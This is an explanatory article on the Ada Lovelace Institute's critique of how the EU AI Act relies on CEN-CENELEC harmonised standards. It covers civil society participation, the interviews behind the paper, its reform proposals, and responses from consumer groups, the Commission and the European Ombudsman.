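# The Ada Lovelace Institute's case for civil society participation in AI Act standards

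## How the AI Act relies on privately written standards

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. It places its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that ranks job applicants and software that identifies people by their faces. The Act states these obligations in broad terms, and two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical standards that turn them into requirements an engineer can follow.

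The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, published a critique of this arrangement, *Inclusive AI governance*, in March 2023, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. Its author, Christine Galvagna, argues that the standards bodies will end up deciding political questions about fundamental rights without the necessary expertise or legitimacy. She asks for more civil society participation in their work and for new sources of public guidance.

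### The New Legislative Framework

The EU has regulated many products in roughly this way since 1985. Laws of this type cover products such as boats and explosives. Under what the EU now calls the New Legislative Framework, the European Parliament and the Council of member states write "essential requirements" into law. These name a result to reach or a hazard to control, without specifying how. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then asks a European standards organisation for a harmonised standard, which supplies the technical solution. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the EU adopted this model because its legislative process was too slow for industry when the laws themselves contained the technical specifications.

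The framework depends on EU institutions making the political choices and standards organisations making only technical ones. Under the Commission's 2015 handbook on standardisation, the Vademecum, legislators have to define essential requirements precisely, because a vague requirement risks giving political power to the standards organisation. The handbook treats the maximum permissible exposure to a hazard, for example, as Parliament's decision. EU law on recreational boats follows this rule by setting noise limits in decibels, so a committee of acoustic engineers can work out how to measure the noise without deciding how much is acceptable.

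### One requirement, step by step

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

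Article 15 requires a company that sells facial recognition to police forces, for example, to make its product accurate enough and to disclose how accurate it is. The article does not specify what level of accuracy is enough, or whether a good average can excuse a high error rate for one group of people.

The European Commission starts the standard-setting process with a standardisation request, a formal decision that lists the legal requirements a standard should cover. It sent one to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. Its list of ten areas includes accuracy, risk management, data quality and human oversight.

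CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, and experts apply to join the committee through their own country's body. Most of those experts work for companies, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. CEN and CENELEC say part of the committee's job is to identify and adopt international standards that already exist or are being developed. But the Commission rejected one such standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, as a basis for one of the Act's requirements because the standard's concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's.

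Seven European Commission officials follow the committee as observers and counsellors. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text. The Commission described their role this way in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions and had opened an inquiry into the process in September 2025.

Once a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open it to a public enquiry, and the national bodies collect and submit comments from their countries. The national bodies then hold a formal vote, which is followed by ratification. In October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki, the two organisations' technical boards decided that delayed AI standards due by the end of 2026 may skip the separate formal vote if the vote at the enquiry stage is favourable.

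The finished standard then goes to the Commission for assessment. Officials from its AI Office, with help from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compare it with the Act and the original request, using a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it should also avoid interpreting the legal requirements. These two criteria are hard to satisfy together where the law uses a word like "appropriate". A standard can meet both by prescribing how to test a face recognition system, but if it also set the lowest acceptable score, it would come close to interpreting the law.

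The Commission can refuse a standard, but it says it may not interfere with the technical content if the standard follows EU procedure and meets the law's requirements. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches each clause to the legal requirement it covers. The Commission cited JTC 21's quality management standard, EN 18286, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

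A standard has no effect under the Act until the Commission cites it. It then forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it, and the Court of Justice held in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in access to such standards. The Commission interprets the ruling as giving nobody a right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because these are not yet law. After citation, Parliament or a member state can formally object that the standard falls short of the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

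### Why firms follow a voluntary standard

Providers do not have to use harmonised standards. A company can design its own solution and argue from the engineering literature that it satisfies Article 15, but it then has to make that case itself. A provider that follows a cited standard gets the presumption of conformity, which means the national regulator must assume that the product complies unless it can prove otherwise. The presumption covers only what the standard covers. If a standard specifies how to measure accuracy but not what level is acceptable, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply only in how it measures accuracy.

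Applying standards can also spare a firm an outside inspection, because some EU product laws let manufacturers that have applied harmonised standards assess their own products. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it meets a further condition. It must have applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, covering all of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. Otherwise, it must pay an outside assessor.

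The same amendment moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It cites the standards' late arrival as one reason. Even if the standards are legally voluntary, the legislators did not want the rules to start without them.

### The ways in for a civil society group

A group that wants a say in an AI standard has four ways in, and only one of them leads anywhere near a vote.

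Annex III organisations have the most privileged status. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, requires the European standards organisations to involve bodies that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and social interests, and it allows the Commission to fund them. To qualify under Annex III of the regulation, a body must be a non-profit with a mandate from national organisations in at least two thirds of the member states, which excludes almost all organisations. Four bodies hold the status: Small Business Standards, the consumer group ANEC, the environmental coalition ECOS and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The European Commission reports that, for standards work in all fields, Small Business Standards receives an average of €1.65 million a year, ANEC €1.37 million, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000.

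These four organisations can put experts in the working groups and even run the groups. Small Business Standards, for example, convenes the JTC 21 group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. But the four cannot vote on the result, because only the national bodies can. Human rights as such are also not among the four categories.

A European or international organisation without Annex III status can apply to a technical committee to become a liaison organisation. It may then send people to meetings and comment on drafts. It has no vote either, and it is not entitled to the funding that Annex III organisations receive. Several groups without Annex III status are active in JTC 21, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies.

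Civil society organisations come closest to having a vote through their national standards body. Each national body that follows JTC 21 runs a "mirror committee", which nominates experts to the European committee and decides the country's comments and vote. Local organisations can apply to join on terms that each national body sets, sometimes including a fee. Members help decide a single national vote, and one campaigner among a dozen company engineers may have little influence on it. Funding is available for individuals through the EU's StandICT scheme, which has paid more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts across all digital fields.

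Anyone can comment in the public enquiry through a national standards body without being a member, but commenters get no vote. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, so outsiders usually first see the text at this late stage, after the committee has settled its structure. Under the rules, the committee's internal platform also lists no affiliation for experts except the national body that appointed them, so even the Commission cannot look up who employs them.

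### What the final Act says about participation and fallbacks

Article 40 of the 2021 proposal that Galvagna analysed contained only the presumption of conformity. The final Article 40 keeps the presumption and extends it to general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie chatbots. Under the final version, the Commission must also consult stakeholders before it sends a request, and participants in standard-setting should seek "a balanced representation of interests" and the effective participation of everyone concerned.

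The duty to seek balanced representation is soft. The same sentence also covers promoting investment, innovation and the growth of the European market, and the article sets no quota and no penalty for an unbalanced committee. The Commission's request adds some pressure by requiring CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have included small firms and societal groups. The 2026 amendment did not change the wording on balance, but it added a duty to request standards that help firms comply with the AI Act and other product laws at the same time.

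Article 67 of the final AI Act adds an advisory forum, which was not in the 2021 proposal. The proposal relied for advice on a board of national authorities, which could issue opinions on technical specifications. The final Act keeps a board alongside the forum. The Commission appoints the forum's members, and its membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. CEN, CENELEC and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency hold permanent seats. The forum gives opinions when the Commission or the board asks for them, and it has no power over standards.

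The forum also arrived late. The Commission has to consult it when preparing a standardisation request, but issued the current request in 2025. The forum's first meeting was set for 19 June 2026, according to the Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2026). That April, civil society groups complained in a letter published by Statewatch (2026) that they still did not know who the members were, seven months after applications closed. The forum now has 174 appointed members, who elected two co-chairs in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that one of the co-chairs comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group.

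As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write common specifications, which are its own technical rules and carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The 2021 version gave the Commission broad power to do this. It could act if no standards existed, if it judged the existing ones insufficient, or if it saw a need to address specific safety or fundamental rights concerns.

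The final version requires the Commission to meet two conditions. The first is that the standards process has failed in one of four ways: no standards organisation accepted the request, the standards missed their deadline, they do not comply with the request, or they "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". The second is that the Official Journal cites no harmonised standard covering the requirements and is unlikely to cite one within a reasonable period. The Commission must also consult the advisory forum on the draft, and a committee of member states must examine it.

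The fundamental rights ground is therefore narrower than it looks, because once the Commission has cited a standard on accuracy, it can no longer use Article 41 to fill a gap in that standard, however serious. It would have to refuse the citation or withdraw it later. The article is less clear about whether citing a standard for one requirement also prevents the Commission from adopting common specifications for others. Such a citation probably does not, since another paragraph has the Commission repeal common specifications only where a newly cited standard covers the same requirements. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that it had no plans at that stage to use the power, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

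## The report's argument, evidence and proposals

Christine Galvagna was the lead author of the Ada Lovelace Institute's paper, and Octavia Reeve, Imogen Parker and Andrew Strait contributed. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab funded the work. Galvagna discloses in footnotes that she applied unsuccessfully for liaison status with CEN-CENELEC in 2021 as part of a student-led non-profit, and that she belongs to a taskforce on AI run by ETUC, the trade union confederation.

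### Noise limits and "acceptable" risk

Galvagna's argument starts from the wording of the law. Article 9 of the AI Act obliges providers to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the risk that remains "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase appears both in the 2021 proposal she analysed and in the text as of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The article does not specify who judges this or on what scale. It requires tests against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but gives no figures for them. This is hard to reconcile with the EU's own rule on precise requirements, which the European Union (2012) also wrote into the preamble of its standardisation regulation.

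Galvagna contrasts this with the law on recreational boats. *Directive 2013/53/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) caps engine noise at 67, 72 or 75 decibels, depending on the engine's power, and allows 3 decibels more for boats with several engines.

Galvagna argues that there is no agreed numerical scale for fundamental rights. Whether a practice violates human rights usually depends on the context and on how a court weighs one right against another. David Filip, who works on standards strategy at Huawei's research centre in Ireland and takes part in JTC 21, gave her an example. He said a technical committee can work out how to minimise the number of workers killed by a machine, but it cannot decide how much intrusion into workers' privacy is acceptable to prevent an injury. He called this an "unsolvable problem" for the committee.

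Older product law also left some requirements undefined, so it differs less from the AI Act than Galvagna suggests. The same boat directive requires "sufficient stability" and "good handling characteristics", which are no more precise than "appropriate" accuracy. According to a footnote in the European Commission's *Vademecum on European Standardisation in support of Union Legislation and policies* (2015), EU machinery law sets no noise limits for machines and does not let harmonised standards set them either.

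But the directive sorts boats into four design categories by wind and waves. A boat in category C has to cope with winds up to force 6 and waves up to two metres, and engineers can test whether its hull has "sufficient" stability in those conditions. There is no comparable measure of a hiring tool's effect on equality. That is a better argument for treating the AI Act as a special case than the lack of a number.

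### A shortlist of ten

James Davenport, a professor of computer science and mathematics at the University of Bath who represents the British Standards Institution (BSI) in JTC 21, explained the problem to Galvagna with hiring software. Suppose that 80 men and 20 women apply for a job, and the software has to choose ten of them for interview. These are some of the lists it could produce:

| Shortlist | Share of women chosen | Share of men chosen | Lower share divided by higher |
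|---|---|---|---|
| 5 men, 5 women | 25% | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 8 men, 2 women | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| 9 men, 1 woman | 5% | 11.25% | 0.44 |

The first list has equal numbers of each gender, and the second matches the gender balance of the applicant pool. The third might come from software that ranks people only by predicted performance. Davenport argued that no UK or EU law specifies which pattern avoids discrimination, yet a program has to implement some answer. He thought it "not reasonable" for policymakers to expect standards bodies to settle a question they had not settled themselves.

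A rule can cover such cases. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), a companion post to the paper, cites the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for detecting employment discrimination. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Of the three shortlists, only the one with eight men and two women passes. The equal list fails because a man's chance of selection is a quarter of a woman's.

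US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, so the example fits Davenport's view. Engineers can apply such a threshold easily enough once a public authority has chosen it. A different authority might reasonably have chosen another, such as one that favours equal lists in occupations that have long excluded women.

### Other places to look for an answer

A vague law would matter less if providers could get a reliable interpretation elsewhere. Galvagna went through the candidates and doubted all of them.

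Article 9 of the proposal required providers to take account of the "state of the art", which the Commission defined in a draft of its standardisation request as a developed stage of technical capability that is accepted as good practice. A company could learn from the state of the art how accurate the best face recognition systems are, but not whether they are accurate enough to justify stopping people in the street.

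The Commission could also send consultants, who are private contractors, to advise the standards committees. In the calls for applicants that Galvagna found, the criteria were a relevant master's degree or industry experience, with no mention of human rights law. She questioned whether contractors should decide, for instance, how much risk to asylum seekers' rights is acceptable in a biometric system. The proposed board of national authorities would have many duties besides giving advice. Member states were to help small firms through special communication channels and supervised test environments, but the proposal gave little detail on either. International standards seemed unlikely to cover the political questions, and few civil society groups had helped write them.

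Galvagna concludes that there is a regulatory gap because neither the Act nor the standards are likely to answer the hard questions about rights, leaving companies to answer them on their own. This was partly a forecast, since the board did not exist in early 2023 and she could judge it only by a short list of its tasks. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, an academic article, also objects to the wording and describes the Commission's approach to acceptable risk as unworkable. Like Galvagna, it supports more guidance from regulators and more involvement of stakeholders, but it also supports amendments that would bring reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations into the legal test.

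### Seven interviews and a workshop

Galvagna interviewed seven people by video call in the spring of 2022 to find out whether civil society could fill the gap. Five of them took part in JTC 21: Filip, Davenport, Ansgar Koene of Ernst & Young, Adam Leon Smith of the company Dragonfly, and Philippe Saint-Aubin, an expert for ETUC. The other two were Chiara Giovannini of the consumer group ANEC and Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress.

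The sample is small and lopsided, as Galvagna acknowledges. The names of JTC 21's members were not public, so she searched for them in news articles and on LinkedIn, and most of the people she found declined to talk. Most national standards bodies did not answer her emails. The interviewees were mostly based in the UK or Brussels, and three of the five from JTC 21 represented the same national body, BSI. JTC 21 was less than a year old and the Commission had not yet finalised its request, so the experts were partly guessing at what they would have to do.

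On 9 June 2022 Galvagna also held an online workshop at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology, for organisations that were not involved in standards. Twenty-five people attended, and fewer than half answered the polls. She had invited groups from every country with a seat in CEN-CENELEC, including some that work on subjects such as poverty. Most of those outside technology policy did not reply or said they felt uncomfortable discussing a topic they did not know. The respondents were therefore probably better prepared for standards work than the average campaigner, so the polls may understate the barriers.

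### What it costs to take part, and what it achieves

Time was the barrier workshop participants named most often. According to Filip and Saint-Aubin, a standard takes two to five years to write, and standards in new fields such as AI take closer to five. Saint-Aubin estimated the work at two to ten hours a month for each standard. That comes to between 48 and 600 hours, although the ten-hour months come mainly when the committee negotiates changes to a draft. JTC 21 works on several standards at once. None of the participants who responded were sure their organisation could spare the time, and most were sure it could not.

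Representatives told Galvagna that they had to attend nearly every meeting to be taken seriously. Some of ANEC's national partners missed meetings and lost their good standing, and with it their say. Towers found that a newcomer who missed one meeting could lose track of the proposal under discussion. She also described the jargon as "a real barrier".

Formal rules exclude many groups from the outset. Fewer than a quarter of those polled had member organisations in at least four countries, which is a condition for liaison status. So few people answered that this means two organisations at most. None had the mandates from two thirds of member states that Annex III status requires.

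Some groups were not interested. Giovannini asked a coalition of fifteen organisations that specialise in AI policy how they would reword the Act's ambiguous requirements, and none responded. Saint-Aubin said national trade unions cared more about standards with tangible effects on workers, such as those on health and safety.

Those who do take part may have little effect on the final text. After commenting on a 60-page standard, Saint-Aubin found ETUC's suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini recalled that ANEC worked on another standard for six years and changed one line. But Filip told Galvagna that industry experts are also "lucky" to see one to three of their lines in the final text, so these examples cannot show that committees treat campaigners worse than industry experts.

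Giovannini's accounts of two disputes are better evidence of industry dominance. In one, a committee was setting the maximum surface temperature of household appliances. ANEC brought evidence from specialists in burns hospitals that the existing norms were unsafe, but the industry representatives preferred to keep them. Giovannini believed they did so because thicker or different materials would have cost more. In the other, a committee made up mainly of experts from Europe's five dominant lift manufacturers chose a colour contrast for lift buttons that was too low for visually impaired people. The Commission refused to cite that standard, so its final check worked, at least in this case.

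Both stories come from one participant and concern physical products. Galvagna herself writes that nothing suggested JTC 21 had the same problem.

### Why participation cannot fill the gap

Before turning to the interviews, Galvagna calls civil society participation the most promising way to fill the regulatory gap, because civil society groups were apparently the only source of non-technical expertise with a record of advising standards bodies on rights. If the law does not say what level of risk is acceptable, perhaps human rights lawyers on the committee could help work it out.

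The experts she interviewed did not want this help because they did not intend to answer the question. Koene said that JTC 21's working groups "dance around" terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because their members feel they have no right to define society's norms. The groups were planning standards on procedures and documentation. Providers would learn which steps to take and what to record, and public authorities could then compare the results with their own thresholds. Leon Smith had seen an international committee on algorithmic bias discuss fairness often but, in the end, not define it.

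Davenport concluded bluntly that having civil society groups interpret the Act was not helpful without a definition from lawmakers. Saint-Aubin, from the union side, did not want committees to make such rules either. He pointed out that unions in different countries may want different things, and that a uniform rule could leave some workers worse off.

A union expert and a Huawei strategist agreed on this finding, which counts in its favour. But it is still a prediction by a handful of people about standards they had barely begun to write. If they were right, Galvagna's claim that the Act "effectively delegates political decisions" to standards organisations needs adjusting, because those organisations would pass the decisions on to individual companies. For example, a maker of hiring software could follow every step in a standard and document the gender balance of its shortlists, but it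 would still have to decide for itself whether a shortlist should include five women or two.

The experts' distinction between procedure and politics is also hard to maintain. In a companion post, the Ada Lovelace Institute asks whether the "representativeness" of a dataset is a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question. Even a standard that prescribes only how to report accuracy has to specify whether to report the average error or the error for each ethnic group, and if it requires only the average, a regulator may never notice a disparity between groups. Giovannini made a similar point about record-keeping, which sounds purely administrative but can determine whether a person has the evidence to challenge a decision.

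Galvagna therefore still supports participation, but for different reasons. She thinks it adds perspectives that engineers lack and counterbalances commercial interests. Koene chairs a group at the engineering association IEEE that was writing a standard on algorithmic bias. Members without a computer science background gave the group the idea for annexes on cultural differences and on the law in different jurisdictions. Filip credited Saint-Aubin with drawing his international working group's attention to decent work, when its other members thought mainly about industry and innovation. He expected wider participation to slow the work down, but thought it was worth the delay because groups that would otherwise have been excluded would be less likely to object later.

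Leon Smith was more selective. He would welcome an expert on homelessness in work on a banking standard, but not necessarily an expert on voting rights.

### Three proposals to widen participation

Galvagna's first proposal is to add categories to Annex III of the standardisation regulation, such as privacy, fair elections and the right to education. She notes that an environmental group currently has a privileged place in work on standards for AI in schools, while a students' group does not. The change would bring funding and access, so it addresses both the narrow range of interests represented and the shortage of staff. Parliament would have to amend the regulation, because the Commission can adjust the criteria for existing categories but cannot create new ones.

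New categories would not be enough without easier entry conditions. The European Commission's handbook provides for one funded organisation per category, and no group in the workshop met the two-thirds rule.

The second proposal is to give more StandICT grants, which pay for experts' time and travel, to people from civil society. The latest call for applications welcomed expertise in privacy and justice but did not mention fundamental rights in general. The scheme's website also gave the impression that the grants were only for international standards work, although they could also fund work in CEN-CENELEC. Of the three participation proposals, this one comes closest to giving civil society a vote, since a grant can support a place in a national delegation. However, company representatives would still be in the majority in the grant holder's national standards body.

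Saint-Aubin warned, however, that unions would lack suitable experts even with more funding. Galvagna's third proposal, a civil society hub, is meant to address this shortage. The Commission would create or fund a centre that explains to organisations why standards matter to them, trains newcomers and translates the jargon. Its staff would attend meetings throughout the process and collect views from groups that can spare only a few hours. ETUC and ANEC already do some of this for unions and consumer groups, and their help is how Towers manages to contribute alongside her other work. She also found that a single training session was enough to interest several colleagues.

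Giovannini put the choice more starkly than Galvagna does, arguing that policymakers should either fund civil society properly or stop using standards to carry out public policy.

### Two proposals for authoritative answers

The other two proposals address the regulatory gap itself. One would have the Commission use common specifications where the harmonised standards do not protect rights adequately. Galvagna wanted the Commission to consult more widely than standards bodies do, including through organisations that involve the public in policymaking. Groups without time for years of meetings could comment once, on the Commission's "Have your say" website.

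This would leave the decision to public authorities, though not directly to elected politicians. Member states vote on common specifications, but Galvagna points out that their representatives in such committees are usually officials from trade and economy ministries. The final Act kept the power to adopt common specifications, but in a narrower form than the one she relied on.

Her last proposal is a benchmarking institute to address the questions that JTC 21 avoids, such as how to measure risk to fundamental rights and what level is acceptable. Koene liked the idea. It came from a European Parliament committee, whose version was more modest. Maydell (2022), in *Draft opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy*, called for a European authority to bring together national bodies for benchmarking and for metrology, the science of measurement. Standards organisations would set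 the standards, and the new authority would work out how to meet and measure them.

Galvagna would give the institute a much larger job. Specialists in measurement could devise a reliable test of how a hiring tool treats men and women, but they are no more entitled than JTC 21's engineers to decide which shortlist is fair. To do that job, the institute would need a mandate from lawmakers and members with legal expertise, and Galvagna does not work out how it would get either. The final Act did not create such an institute.

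She also raises the possibility of not relying on European standards for AI at all, but leaves it as a question for policymakers.

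## Competing views of who should settle rights questions

Few published works appear to respond to Galvagna's paper by name. Marion Ho-Dac, a law professor at Artois University who also volunteers on the French standards body's AI committee, does so in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In a footnote, she cites Galvagna as sharing her opinion that CEN and CENELEC should carry out reforms that the four Annex III organisations had proposed. In ECOS's *Annex III proposals for CEN CENELEC governance review* (2022), those organisations sought governance changes that would secure "effective participation" for underrepresented groups. Ho-Dac does not address Galvagna's finding that participation alone would leave the hard questions unanswered.

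Most of the debate has gone on without reference to Galvagna. Consumer groups, the Commission, campaigners against corporate lobbying and legal scholars have given different answers to the question she raised.

### Keeping rights out of standards

Chiara Giovannini of ANEC told Galvagna that policymakers should either fund civil society properly or stop using standards to carry out public policy. In January 2024, ANEC and BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, published *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’*, which proposed banning harmonised standards on some subjects and strengthening civil society's role in the rest.

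Under the ban, a harmonised standard could not define or legally interpret ethical values or the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also could not cover religion, ideology or matters that belong to employers and unions. ANEC and BEUC suggest borrowing from a German DIN standard on the principles of standardisation.

For all other standards, they want more public funding and a right for groups like ANEC to chair technical committees. They would also let the Commission name extra civil society organisations in each standardisation request, and those organisations would get free access to the work if they contributed actively. The Commission could then bring a students' group into work on AI in schools, as Galvagna also wanted, without adding a category to Annex III.

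The case for banning standards bodies from settling rights questions rests on legitimacy. Article 10 of the 2021 proposal required providers to examine their data for "possible biases" but did not define bias, so whoever writes the definition helps decide whom the law protects. ANEC and BEUC argue that standards bodies, where most experts come from industry, lack both the democratic legitimacy and the expertise to write that definition.

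Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, also point out that harmonised standards had never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights. The closest case is privacy. The European standards organisations adopted a standard on privacy by design in 2022, but Ho-Dac expected that it would not be cited in the Official Journal and so would not give a presumption of conformity.

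If standards committees are barred from deciding rights questions, someone else still has to decide them, so ANEC and BEUC would let a law rely on harmonised standards only if the law defined its requirements precisely. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, would examine each proposal before the Commission issued it.

Others have suggested what a more precise AI Act might contain. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, asked lawmakers in *The role of standards and standardisation processes* to do more to settle the "legal and political elements" of risk management in Article 9. Ho-Dac cites a proposal by the legal scholar Martin Ebers for binding rules on which types of bias are prohibited. The final Act still refers to "acceptable" risk and "appropriate" accuracy. If lawmakers cannot agree on more exact terms, a ban would leave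 a maker of hiring software with less guidance than it has now.

The boundary is also hard to draw, as ANEC and BEUC concede, because even a rule about what to measure can narrow what counts as evidence of discrimination.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the regulation that ANEC and BEUC wanted to amend. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. The Commission's stated aims differ from those of the consumer groups. It wants to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four and to widen participation for smaller firms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also clarify the use of common specifications, the fallback Galvagna relied on.

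### The Commission's defence of the present system

The Commission does not accept that it has handed over any political power. According to its 2015 handbook, a standardisation request only recognises the technical role of the standards organisations.

In its 12 February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission describes standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. It considers industry's role "central" because turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes engineering expertise, and because companies are the main users of the result. Public authorities keep control because they write the request, monitor the drafting, assess the finished standard and can object to it after citation.

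This has practical advantages. Following a cited standard gives a company legal certainty, which *Standardised bias?*, an opinion piece on the role of the standards bodies, treats as a way to win over AI companies around the world. The Commission's monitoring is also substantive. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems, such as with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

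The Commission attached a statement from CEN and CENELEC to its reply. The statement addresses openness but not whether the two bodies should decide questions about rights. They point to the public enquiry, which is open to all interested parties, and say they have done more than is customary to inform the public about AI standards, citing a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. ETUC coordinates the newsletter, so part of the outreach they cite is the work of a civil society participant.

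The Commission has changed how it describes its own responsibility. In early 2025 it told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content that the standards organisations produce "or the way in which they produce it". The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, thought this hard to reconcile with recent case law. A year later the Commission acknowledged a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but complained that the group had quoted its earlier answer incompletely.

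The final assessment is weakest where the law is vague. If the law asks only for "appropriate" accuracy, an official has nothing definite to compare a standard with. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, doubted that the committee's work was purely technical. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, her September 2025 letter opening the inquiry, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would also have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights.

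### Opening up the process

Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying in the EU, had prompted that inquiry with a complaint in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards, and to make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent. It also asked for public minutes and working documents and for a better balance of interests on the committees.

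Its legal argument combines two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law and that the Commission must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org*, two non-profits asked the Commission for free access to toy safety standards. A lower EU court rejected their claim in 2021, partly because standards are not mandatory and people can read them for free in certain libraries. On appeal in 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure.

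Corporate Europe Observatory goes further, arguing that if a finished standard is law, the process that produces it must also meet the openness requirements that apply to lawmaking.

The Commission replied that the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts and minutes, because they are not yet law. It also said it must refuse access to them, since disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

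The argument that drafts are not yet law is not very convincing, because a bill before the European Parliament is not yet law either and anyone can read it. The commercial argument for withholding drafts is better, because standards bodies earn part of their income by selling standards, but publishing a list of the experts' employers would not compete with those sales. The Commission has also cited personal data protection as a reason not to publish minutes.

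In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission called transparency a key principle of standardisation and noted that it is part of CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct. The same code restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

Corporate Europe Observatory proposed the rules for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies, as a model for JTC 21. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in a separate inquiry that, under those rules, agendas and minutes should be available in a public register. The Commission objected that members of expert groups must also declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 applied this rule, companies that provide AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose much of its expertise. That is a good reason not to adopt all the rules,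 but JTC 21 could publish names and minutes without excluding anyone.

In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked Commission officials to meet her team and discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more transparency.

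The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 largely favoured the Commission. She found no maladministration, according to the summary in her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, gives standards a "meaningful substantive review" before approving them, and was working to increase civil society participation. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

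The decision strengthens the Commission's claim that it supervises the process properly, but it covers only administration, and a well-administered process can still let the wrong people decide. Openness has the same limitation. Published minutes might show which company had argued for a weak requirement on bias, but they would not give the committee any more authority to set requirements on bias. Campaigners would also need time and technical knowledge to use the minutes.

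### Writing rights into standards

Ho-Dac agrees with critics that companies dominate the standards bodies, that the bodies' procedures are less open than a legislature's, and that they lack the competence to regulate fundamental rights. But she sees these problems as reasons to reform the process, and thinks the standards should still take rights into account. The AI Act treats harm to fundamental rights as one of the main risks of high-risk systems, so a risk management standard that left out rights would omit much of the risk it is supposed to cover.

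She also argues that companies need the help. Whether a practice violates a right depends on the case, but a company has to know in advance what to do. Under the Act, it also carries out the risk assessment itself. A standard could give it a method. For example, JTC 21 might write a separate standard on assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights. A maker of hiring software would then have to work out which rights its product affects, what those rights mean and what limits apply to them. The Dutch government published an assessment of this kind for algorithms in 2022.

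*Standardised bias?* notes that the Commission's 2023 standardisation request asked for procedures to detect bias and "proxy discrimination", which can occur when software relies on something like a postcode that correlates with ethnicity.

Ho-Dac thinks the law, not standards, should decide how much infringement of a right is acceptable. This puts her closer to ANEC and BEUC than their proposals suggest. They disagree mainly about whether a standards committee can write anything useful on rights without making that decision.

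ANEC and BEUC distinguish "access", which lets a group take part, from "effective participation", which lets it influence the result. Ho-Dac wants civil society groups and independent researchers to discuss rights with the engineers, and legal experts and social scientists to review the drafts regularly. For harmonised standards that involve fundamental rights, she would also require members of the European Parliament or other representatives of the EU legislature to take part in the work. This would add some democratic legitimacy, but she does not explain how politicians would find time for years of technical meetings or what power they would have there.

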